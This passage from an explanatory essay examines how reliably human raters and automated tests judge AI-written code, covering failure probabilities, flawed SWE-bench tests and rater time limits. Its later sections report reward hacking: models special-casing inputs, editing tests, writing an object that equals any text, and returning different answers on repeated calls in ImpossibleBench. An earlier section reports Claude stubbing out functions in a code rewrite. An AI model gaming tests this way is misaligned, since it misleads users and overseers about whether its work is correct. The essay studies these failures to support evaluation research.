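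Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, as do models from the same developer. Using models from different developers to generate the alternatives should therefore give a tool more chances to find a disagreement, though the study measured agreement on tasks such as multiple-choice questions rather than on programs.

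Larger programs are harder for all three systems. *Intent Formalization* notes that generating enough alternatives takes a lot of computation when the code is long or the task involves several functions. APEL could take several minutes to find one small database, so Zhong and colleagues prepared the databases in advance. Ferdowsi and colleagues used only self-contained tasks, because live displays work poorly with complex programs and need small inputs that show clearly what the code does.

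## What a passing test run leaves unknown

The four views of execution access differ first on how much a passing test run proves, which depends on how often the program fails and how the rater picks the tests.

### Inputs nobody tried

Suppose a faulty program gives a wrong output on a share p of all inputs, and a rater tests it on k inputs picked at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching the fault is therefore

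1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the faulty second-largest function, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, p is 0.135 on lists of three whole numbers between 1 and 10, so three random lists would expose the fault 35% of the time. With numbers up to 1,000, p is about 0.0015, and a rater would need more than 1,500 random lists for a 90% chance of exposing it. The table includes 34 tests because APPS problems have that many on average.

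| Share of inputs that fail | Caught by 3 tests | Caught by 34 tests | Tests needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | Almost always | 4 |
| 13.5% | 35% | 99% | 16 |
| 5% | 14% | 83% | 45 |
| 1% | 3% | 29% | 230 |
| 0.15% | 0.4% | 5% | 1,536 |

These figures assume that the rater recognises every wrong output. A rater who recognised only 70% of them, as Basili and Selby's testers did, would reject the second-largest function 26% of the time after running it on three random lists, instead of 35%.

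The formula also shows that a faulty program can pass every test it is given. A program that fails on 53% of inputs will pass four random tests about 5% of the time, and one that fails on 8% will pass 34 random tests about 6% of the time.

Raters don't pick their tests at random, though. In one case that Wen and colleagues published, a wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the reference tests. If the four tests had been drawn independently from the reference set, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance (0.268⁴) of passing them all. To have a 50% chance, it would have needed an 84% chance of passing each test. The rater's tests seem to have been much easier for this program than the reference tests.

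The researchers chose this single case to illustrate their point, and they had roughly 100 wrong programs from the same model to choose from. If each of those programs had passed 26.8% of the reference tests and faced four random tests, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed all four by luck. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, but a rater's tests are often variations on one idea and tend to pass or fail together. The raters' habits in the pilot study are better evidence that raters choose easy tests.

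People who write reference tests usually look for hard cases rather than sampling everyday inputs at random, so the program may have worked on more than 26.8% of the inputs a user would type. A rater who thinks of the right kind of input also does far better than the formula predicts, since [5, 5, 3] exposes the bug in the second-largest function every time.

A pass also applies only to the version of the program that was tested. This matters on platforms such as BigCodeArena, where users ask for changes after trying a program. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model revise its answers to 30 short Python tasks three times, even if they were already correct. When the model received up-to-date test results, 82% of its programs were correct after the first revision but 67% after the second, because it broke some that had been working. Larger models should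 break fewer working programs, but a rater would still need to repeat earlier tests after each change.

### Reference tests that accept wrong programs

The same arithmetic applies to the reference tests that researchers use to decide whether a rater was right. In 2023 a project called EvalPlus extended the HumanEval collection with 80 times as many tests. Gao and colleagues note that EvalPlus showed that a small set of tests can overestimate how many programs are correct.

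Most recent audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 that takes real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes tests taken from the developers' fix, which the model never sees. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, now called SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

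*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something those files don't cover. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier estimates of how common wrong but passing patches are. In a manual analysis of 251 patches from one agent, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In a study of three systems, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

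Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher figure by strengthening the tests. They had a language model write tests for code that the patch affected but the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write deliberately faulty versions of the developers' fix that still passed, and added tests to catch these. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones. The patches came from the 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

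In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, so they would have failed with a numeric password. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong under a new test. A programmer might reply that nobody asked for numeric passwords, in which case the new test is too strict and the patches are fine.

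The model that writes tests like these can see the developers' fix, so the tests can require incidental details of that fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 with new tests tied to details of the original fix, and revised or removed those tests. The 20% figure still depends on the judgements behind the remaining tests.

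### Reference tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

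In one task, a diagram-drawing tool must take account of Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test checks its behavior. Another task describes only one of three problems with a mathematical function, but its tests check all three.

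OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, so flaws were likely to be common among them. If every other task were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates 5% to 10%.

OpenAI recommended the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers classed 34.1% that way. Some of these tasks had tests that were too weak rather than too strict. The reviewers also disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers picked weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

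Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked only for tests that were too strict. They asked two language models to imagine competent developers who had read the task description but not the tests, and to judge whether every reasonable fix those developers might write would pass. They flagged a task when both models said no. On tasks already known to be either overly strict or sound, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. Correcting the Verified figure for both error rates leaves it at about 23%, if the known tasks were typical.

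To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the strict requirements, then retested 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test would let some patches pass whether or not they were correct, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. The difference supports the flags, although passing a loosened test doesn't prove that a patch is correct. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 leading submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

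METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports far fewer wrongful rejections. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a change to a project.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 Verified tasks. The maintainers found valid patches for only one task, but with so few tasks, the true share could be close to 20%. They may also have been stricter than a loosened test and rejected patches that Aggarwal and Hu would have counted as passing.

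### What a faulty answer key does to a rater's score

When the reference tests are wrong about a program, a rater who judges it correctly appears to have made a mistake. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports error rates for SWE-bench Pro's tests, estimated by having a language model judge patches for 30 random tasks. The tests accepted 8.5% of the patches the model judged wrong and rejected 24% of those it judged correct. The estimates come from Datacurve, whose competing benchmark did much better in the same comparison. They may be too high, but they show how much unreliable tests could distort a rater's measured accuracy.

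Given 1,000 correct programs and 1,000 wrong ones, the tests would reject 240 of the correct programs and 915 of the wrong ones, so the key would list 1,155 programs as wrong. A rater who never made a mistake would approve the 240 correct programs among them, and would seem to have a false positive rate of 21%. The table gives the same calculation for a rater who makes some mistakes, assuming they are independent of the key's mistakes.

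| | Perfect rater: true | Perfect rater: measured | Ordinary rater: true | Ordinary rater: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs approved | 0% | 21% | 30% | 40% |
| Correct programs rejected | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| All verdicts mistaken | 0% | 16% | 25% | 34% |

If raters and tests miss the same faults, the key can make raters look better than they are. Gao and colleagues express the general relationship for two checks with false positive rates f₁ and f₂:

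chance that both accept a wrong program = f₁f₂ + D,

where D is zero if the two checks make their mistakes independently and positive if they tend to make the same ones. A rater who approves 30% of wrong programs and a set of tests that accepts 8.5% would both accept about 2.6% of them if D were zero. If the rater missed every fault that the tests missed, both would accept 8.5%. The key would list those programs as correct and give the rater credit for approving them. Ignoring the correct programs that the tests reject, the rater's measured false positive rate would be 23% instead of 30%.

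This kind of overlap is plausible, since a rater and a test author may both forget repeated values. In the extreme case, a rater who only ran the reference tests would get a perfect score while approving every wrong program that passes them.

A faulty key is less of a problem when researchers compare two groups of verdicts. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters' false positive rate was 18.3 percentage points higher for the trained model than for the starting model. Suppose a share m of the programs that failed the APPS tests were in fact correct. If f is the raters' true false positive rate and g their false negative rate, then

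measured false positive rate = (1 − m)f + m(1 − g).

If m and g were the same for both models, the errors in the key would have multiplied the difference between the models by 1 − m, making the rise look smaller rather than creating it. With m at 10%, the true rise would be about 20 points. The APPS problems also specify their outputs quite precisely, so their tests probably reject fewer correct programs than SWE-bench's do.

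### A fault that ordinary tests miss

McAleese and colleagues give an example of a program that would pass most tests a rater is likely to try. A user asks for a Python function that takes a file's path and returns the opened file, but only if the file is inside the directory `/safedir`. The task comes from an earlier study of whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant. ChatGPT's solution used `startswith` to check whether the file's full path began with the directory's name.

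`/safedir2` also begins with `/safedir`, so a person who can create or name directories could get round the restriction. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location, is another way round it.

| Path | Should the function open it? | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | Yes | Allows it |
| `/etc/passwd` | No | Refuses it |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | No | Refuses it, if the program has already resolved the `..` |
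| `/safedir2/notes.txt` | No | Allows it |
| `/safedir/link`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | No | Allows it, unless the program has followed the link first |

A rater would probably try the first two paths, and a careful one might try the third. The function handles all three correctly. Even a rater who thought of `/safedir2/notes.txt` could miss the fault in a fresh sandbox, where no such file exists. Python would raise a file-not-found error, which the rater might mistake for a refusal. To see the program fail, the rater has to create `/safedir2` and put a file in it.

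CriticGPT, a language model McAleese and colleagues trained to criticise code, pointed out both weaknesses and suggested Python's `commonpath` function, which compares whole directory names and so treats `/safedir2/notes.txt` and `/safedir` as sharing only the root directory. But `commonpath` doesn't follow links, so the program would also need to work out where each link leads before checking the path. A rater who tested the suggested repair only on `/safedir2` would see it pass and could miss the fault with links.

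The detection formula is a poor guide to faults like these. Very few paths in ordinary use start with `/safedir2`, so p is tiny and random testing is very unlikely to find the fault. In most programs, a fault with such a small p would rarely do harm, but an attacker can look for the input that makes a security check fail and use it every time.

Reading the code has an advantage here, because a rater who knows that comparing paths as text is risky can spot the problem from a single line, though a rater who doesn't know this may find the line sensible. A tool that runs several programs and looks for disagreements could also help, but only if one of the programs has a better check and the tool creates a directory with a similar name.

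### Code that passes and that maintainers would still reject

Some programs pass the tests but still aren't good enough to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The early-2025 agents often got the main functionality right, but the projects could not easily use their code as it stood. METR checked for functional errors, missing tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other problems with code quality.

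The reviewers in that study were METR's own staff. For its larger study in 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

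Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

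The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches that were already in their projects, which would have raised the human score. As a second check, METR counted patches that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, and the models' scores were again about half of what the tests suggested.

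The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The frequency of each problem varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches than its predecessor but also more that did not do what the task required. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models.

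Only the first two reasons mean that the tests accepted a wrong program. A badly written patch can still be correct, and approving a correct patch is not a false positive. Whether the rater should reject it depends on whether the task covers style as well as correctness.

The models in the study had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do, and suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was from 2025, and later ones may do better. The maintainers could not use their projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code. METR told them only that the patches had passed a set of tests, and they still found bugs in some of the patches.

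## Whether raters have the time and skill to test

The four views also differ on what raters do once they can run code. OpenAI's study of CriticGPT shows how experienced raters performed with the tools and plenty of time.

### Fifty minutes and an interpreter

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review model-written Python code and write a critique of its problems. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, look things up in reference manuals, and decline an example, which they did 4% of the time. They took a median of about 50 minutes per example, although answers in the study's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines.

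The researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one, so that they would know which bugs there were to find. They asked for bugs that a model critic would miss at least once in three attempts. Contractors who had not written the critiques then rated whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug. Human critiques mentioned it much less often than those from ChatGPT or CriticGPT, even though the models saw only the question and answer and ran no code.

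A contractor who missed the inserted bug might still have rejected the program for a different serious fault, which the measure would still record as a miss. A critique that makes more claims is also more likely to mention any particular bug, and the models' critiques contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors' did.

McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques and ranked three explanations for the gap. The main one is that contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. This explanation matters less for a rater who only gives a verdict.

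Contractors sometimes lacked domain knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and running the code may not make up for this. In one of the published sample critiques, for example, CriticGPT points out a missing tampering check in a pair of human-written functions that encrypt and decrypt a message. The encryption step produces a tag for detecting tampering, but the code discards it. If a rater encrypts a message in a format the library accepts and then decrypts it, the original comes back and nothing seems wrong. To expose the weakness, the rater would have to alter the encrypted message before decrypting it, and someone who doesn't know what the tag is for has no reason to try that.

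In another sample, the decryption function returns raw bytes instead of text. A rater who knows nothing about encryption could notice this after one run, because Python would print `b'hello'` instead of `'hello'`.

The last explanation is that some of the bugs were hard to find. Bugs that contractors had caught during ordinary ChatGPT training were easier to find and less severe than the inserted ones, so the inserted bugs may exaggerate how much raters miss in everyday work. But the ordinary set is skewed towards easy bugs, because it contains only bugs that a person had already found.

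McAleese and colleagues do not record how often the contractors ran the code. Every contractor who wrote a critique could run it, so the study can't show how much that helped. Even with 50 minutes and the ability to run the code, these contractors did not match a model that only read it.

A smaller experiment in the same paper did not let contractors run code. They saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early model did not help significantly. The experiment measured verdicts directly, but it had no matching group that could run the code. Adding one would have tested how much running code helps with the kind of choice raters make.

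Contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques when they started from a model's critique, which they could edit, than when they worked alone. They often deleted some of the model's comments and less often added their own, and the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's. Being able to run the code could be especially useful here, because a rater who is given a specific claim about a bug knows what to test.

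### What a careful preference costs

Raters get much less than 50 minutes for most training comparisons. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, had 18 developers compare pairs of short Python programs. Almost all had more than two years' programming experience, and 43% rated their Python as advanced. Three developers judged each pair, taking an average of 7.8 minutes each, or 23.4 minutes in total. They estimated the cost at $6.10 per pair using California's minimum wage, so experienced developers would normally cost more.

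One program in each pair was better by an objective standard: it passed tests that the other failed, ran faster, or lacked a known security weakness. Liu and colleagues report that between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks remained unsolved, depending on the standard. These figures count a tie as half a success. Separating the ties gives a clearer picture:

| What the developers judged | Average time each | Majority right | Tied or undecided | Majority wrong | Published score |
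|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6.8 min | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | About 9 min | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | About 9 min | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% | 59.7% |

When judging security, the developers rarely preferred the weaker program, and they saw no difference in about three-quarters of the pairs. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three standards, so they were not simply giving up on questions they found hard.

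On correctness, the developers did much better than the models of the time, the best of which scored 68.9%. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the CriticGPT result. The developers had two programs to compare, knew that one might be better, and combined three opinions. The people compared with CriticGPT each worked alone on one program and had to describe a specific bug. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so humans probably no longer have this lead on correctness.

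It is unclear whether the developers ran the programs. Liu and colleagues do not describe giving them an environment to run code in, but the developers cite manual testing in their notes as one reason they felt surer about correctness than about efficiency or security. Some may have copied the code into their own editors.

The developers' mistakes about correctness often involved details of the request. One task asked for a count of lower-case letters with odd character codes, and all three developers overlooked the words "lower-case". A developer who had forgotten that requirement might have tested only lower-case strings, or seen a capital letter counted without recognizing the error. In another task, the programs differed only when the input was zero, and the developers could not tell them apart. Running both programs on zero would have revealed the difference in seconds, but a developer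 would have had to think of testing zero.

Liu and colleagues list three obstacles to judging arbitrary programs by execution. They have automatic checks in mind, but a rater would meet the same problems:

- Setting up the program can be complicated. It may need particular hardware, such as a graphics processor, or exact versions of other software that the code does not name.
- The code may be incomplete, for example a single function taken from a larger project.
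- Execution itself has overhead, in computing resources and in waiting time.

If a rater has eight minutes per program and installing the libraries takes five, only three are left to test and judge it. A platform can remove some of this work by installing libraries automatically, as BigCodeArena does, but it can't supply a missing part of the user's project.

### When people run code and when they skim it

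Studies suggest that programmers often give an AI assistant's code only a quick look. Ferdowsi et al. cite earlier work by Barke et al. and Liang et al., who found that programmers run suggestions less often than they glance over them or rely on type checking, in which the editor flags some mismatched kinds of data. Running code takes longer, and Wang et al. found that it also interrupts people's work. These findings rank the habits by frequency but don't measure what share of suggestions programmers accept without running them.

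The 17 people in Ferdowsi and colleagues' experiment usually read the suggested programs first, with anything from a glance to a thorough inspection, and then tried some of them. The share of time they spent in the panel of suggestions depended on the task, with a median of 32% when finding the most common pair of letters and 17% when analysing a table of data.

They gave two reasons for running the data-table programs sooner. The code called unfamiliar library functions, so they learned little from reading it. They also assumed the program had to work only on the table in front of them, while the letter-pair function should work on any string. For the letter-pair task they focused more on the code itself, and ten of the 17 mentioned wanting it to be short or readable.

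Both reasons are sensible, but they make people most likely to run code when one good result seems enough. People were more inclined to judge code by its style when it was a function that had to handle any input, even though such a function needs more testing.

Pay can also affect whether raters run tests. Wen and colleagues paid raters who claimed certainty $8 more for a right verdict than for a wrong one, so a test that raised the chance of being right by 10 percentage points was worth 80 cents to them. If the test took five minutes, they earned the equivalent of $9.60 an hour for running it. A rater paid a flat fee per program earns nothing extra for running the test and could have spent the five minutes on the next program.

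### Looking longer at code from a model

Raters might compensate for skipping tests by reading model-written code more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. Two of the files had passages labelled as written by a language model. People had actually written all the original code, and some participants saw the same passages with the label and others without it, so any difference came from the label.

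Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, particularly complex ones. The time their eyes rested on the code rose by about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage and by about five seconds (33%) for a six-line passage with nested conditions. The label made little difference on very short passages.

The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change this distance. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. That may be too strong, because someone can think harder about a line without moving their eyes differently. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reviewers who looked at faulty code for longer found more faults.

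The experiment can't show whether the extra seconds helped. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but did not score whether participants found them. They also supplied no tests, because they wanted to study reading.

The interviews give some idea of how reviewers divide their work between reading and testing. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all code. Among the other 12, those who trusted models more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted them less checked the logic. One engineer would glance at the code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on the test cases. Another thought model-written code was especially likely to pass the tests and still be wrong. Even with the same tools, these two reviewers would spend ten minutes on the same program very differently.

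### A million lines in eleven days

In all these studies, one person could at least read the whole program. Models now also produce programs that nobody could read in the time available. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and the Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

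Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. The finished change added more than a million lines. Khojah and colleagues' participants had up to ten minutes for 77 lines, and at that pace one person would need about 2,200 hours to review it, or more than a year of full-time work. Sumner relied on other checks:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it | How much it covered |
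|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules for the translation | Sumner and Claude reviewers | The two documents that guided it |
| Reading the new code | Two Claude reviewers for each change | Every line |
| Watching for recurring problems | Sumner | Outputs of the automated work, over most of the 11 days |
| Running tests | Automated test machines | Bun's existing tests, on six platforms |
| Deciding to adopt the new version | Sumner | The whole program |

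The Claude reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults that the Rust compiler had accepted. In one, the program handed an object to a library that would close it slightly later, but freed the object's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. To see the problem, a human reviewer would need to know how that library works, just as the contractors needed to know how theirs worked.

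Sumner mostly looked for faults in the process. When Claude replaced functions with placeholders to get code to compile, and began justifying its workarounds in long comments, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The problem stopped within hours. A person who never read most of the code could still correct a mistake that affected many parts of it.

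The tests were unusually well suited to the job. They contained about a million assertions, and because they were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, they could run unchanged on the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run on the test machines, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. According to a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped, before the team adopted the new version on 14 May.

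A few days into rewriting Bun in Rust with AI, Sumner saw that much of the test suite passed and that the new code closely matched the old, and decided to adopt the new version if it could be finished. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that repeating such a fast rewrite requires a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the program well.

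Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had failed to catch many bugs in the Zig version, so they could hardly justify adopting a million lines that Kelley calls unreviewed. Kelley, who created Zig, has an interest in the dispute, as does Sumner. Kelley is right that passing those tests did not make the program correct, but in the translation they were only meant to show that the new version still did what the old one did. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had affected the Zig version, although about 4% of the new code is in sections marked `unsafe`, where the compiler checks less.

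The results since then give each side some support. According to the Linux.org.ru report, there were 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and then broke), and the developers say they have fixed them all. The team also did 11 rounds of security review afterwards. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since a release on 17 June. Willison (2026) found signs of it in an installed copy and quotes Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed".

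A rater with minutes to judge such a program could not repeat these checks. Even running the supplied tests would be difficult, because some write gigabytes of data or start about 10,000 processes, and the test machines split the suite into 60 parts on Linux. Reading a sample of the code would not help much either. The original program had 1,448 files averaging 370 lines, so reading one average file would take about 48 minutes at the pace above, roughly as long as OpenAI's contractors spent on a short answer. If the 19 regressions were each in a different file, a randomly chosen file would have about a 1.3% chance of containing one.

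When a model translates an existing program into another language, the rater can run the original to get the expected output for any input. If the model instead writes a large program from a new request, the rater may have no earlier version to compare it with and no tests except those the model wrote. The rater could still try the features they know best, or check that the tests cover what the user asked for and that the model has not weakened them.

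## What changes when models are trained against raters' tests

Passing a rater's tests is good evidence that a program is correct only if a wrong program would probably have failed them. If developers reward a model for passing the kinds of tests that raters write, more of its wrong programs will tend to pass, so passing becomes weaker evidence.

### The same pass before and after training

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. Let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and q the share of its wrong programs that pass the rater's tests. If correct programs always pass, then

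probability that a passing program is correct = c / (c + (1 − c)q).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and all the correct ones pass the rater's tests. If 10% of the wrong ones also pass, 500 of the 550 passing programs are correct, so a rater who sees a pass can be 91% confident that the program is correct. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to 80%, 500 of the 900 passing programs are correct, and the rater can be only 56% confident.

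| Wrong programs that pass | Confidence after a pass, if 50% of programs are correct | If 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 56% | 83% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |

Training usually also makes more programs correct, which offsets some of the loss. But if 80% of wrong programs pass the tests, 89% of all programs would have to be correct for a pass to justify 91% confidence again that a program is correct.

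Raters would have trouble noticing the change, because each run looks the same as before and they may never learn which of their verdicts were wrong. The developer would see the share of passing programs rise from 55% to 90%, which looks like progress.

A rater who knows these figures can still run the tests without harm, because a failure shows that the program is wrong and a pass never lowers the probability that it is correct. Tests do harm when raters trust a pass as much as they used to, or stop reading the code after seeing one.

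The same calculation applies to Wen and colleagues' experiment, where raters approved 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after it. Suppose half the programs are correct and raters approve 65% of the correct ones both before and after training. An approved program would then have a 69% chance of being correct before training and a 58% chance after it. The drop is smaller than in the example above, partly because these raters' approvals were weaker evidence even before training.

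### Rewarding all the tests instead of two

Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a stricter reward, which a program earned only by passing all of its problem's tests in APPS rather than only the two simplest. Raters then judged the model's programs on 160 questions chosen at random from the original 250.

This model became more correct. Raters' approval and false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Whether execution access becomes misleading after training therefore depends on what the training rewards.

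Using more tests strengthens the incentive to fix rare faults. A program that gives the wrong answer on 5% of inputs would pass two randomly chosen tests 90% of the time and 34 tests, the APPS average, about 17% of the time. A correct program always passes, so fixing the fault raises the expected reward by 0.10 with two tests and by 0.83 with 34. Wen and colleagues used the two easiest tests available, so their reward probably gave the model even less incentive to fix such a fault.

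The comparison is limited because the same APPS tests supplied both the reward and the standard of correctness, so a program with a fault those tests miss would have counted as correct. The raters also judged fewer questions than in the main experiment. Finally, Wen and colleagues changed the reward from two easy tests to the full set in one step, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from having more tests and how much from having harder or more varied ones.

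It also doesn't show how to get better tests from raters, who would struggle to write 34 in ten minutes. If good tests already exist, developers can use them directly, without asking a rater to judge correctness. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, describes DeepSWE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with tests as the only source of reward. It solved 42.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt.

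Raters could then concentrate on what tests measure badly, such as readability. In Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment, a model rewarded only for choosing the right answer generally gave unconvincing explanations, and raters often said they were unsure. A model rewarded only for passing tests might similarly write correct programs that people find hard to read or maintain.

### How models exploit automated tests

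Replacing raters with tests also gives the model something new to exploit. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case involving GenProg, a system that evolved programs by trial and error. GenProg was supposed to sort a list, but the test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed by returning an empty list.

Language models have found other ways to pass tests without solving the task. Suppose `sorted(xs)[-2]`, the faulty second-largest function, fails a test that expects 3 for [5, 5, 3]. A model could add a line that returns 3 for exactly that list, which is called special-casing. The program would then pass the test but still get [7, 7, 2] wrong. The model could also edit the test to expect 5. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

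*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this. It took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written request, so that no program could both follow the request and pass. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to reject 7. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was flawed.

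OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. In another version of the SWE-bench tasks, where the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

When tests contradicted each other, Claude models mostly edited them, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks to pass. In one case, the tests required a single value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that Python would treat as equal to any text, so both tests passed. Another trick was to count how many times the tests called a function and return a different answer the second time.

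Instructions made a large difference in some cases. GPT-5 passed 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests when given a loose prompt, but only 1% when given the strictest one. On SWE-bench, giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic runs a similar evaluation on its own models. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

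### Tasks with an honest solution

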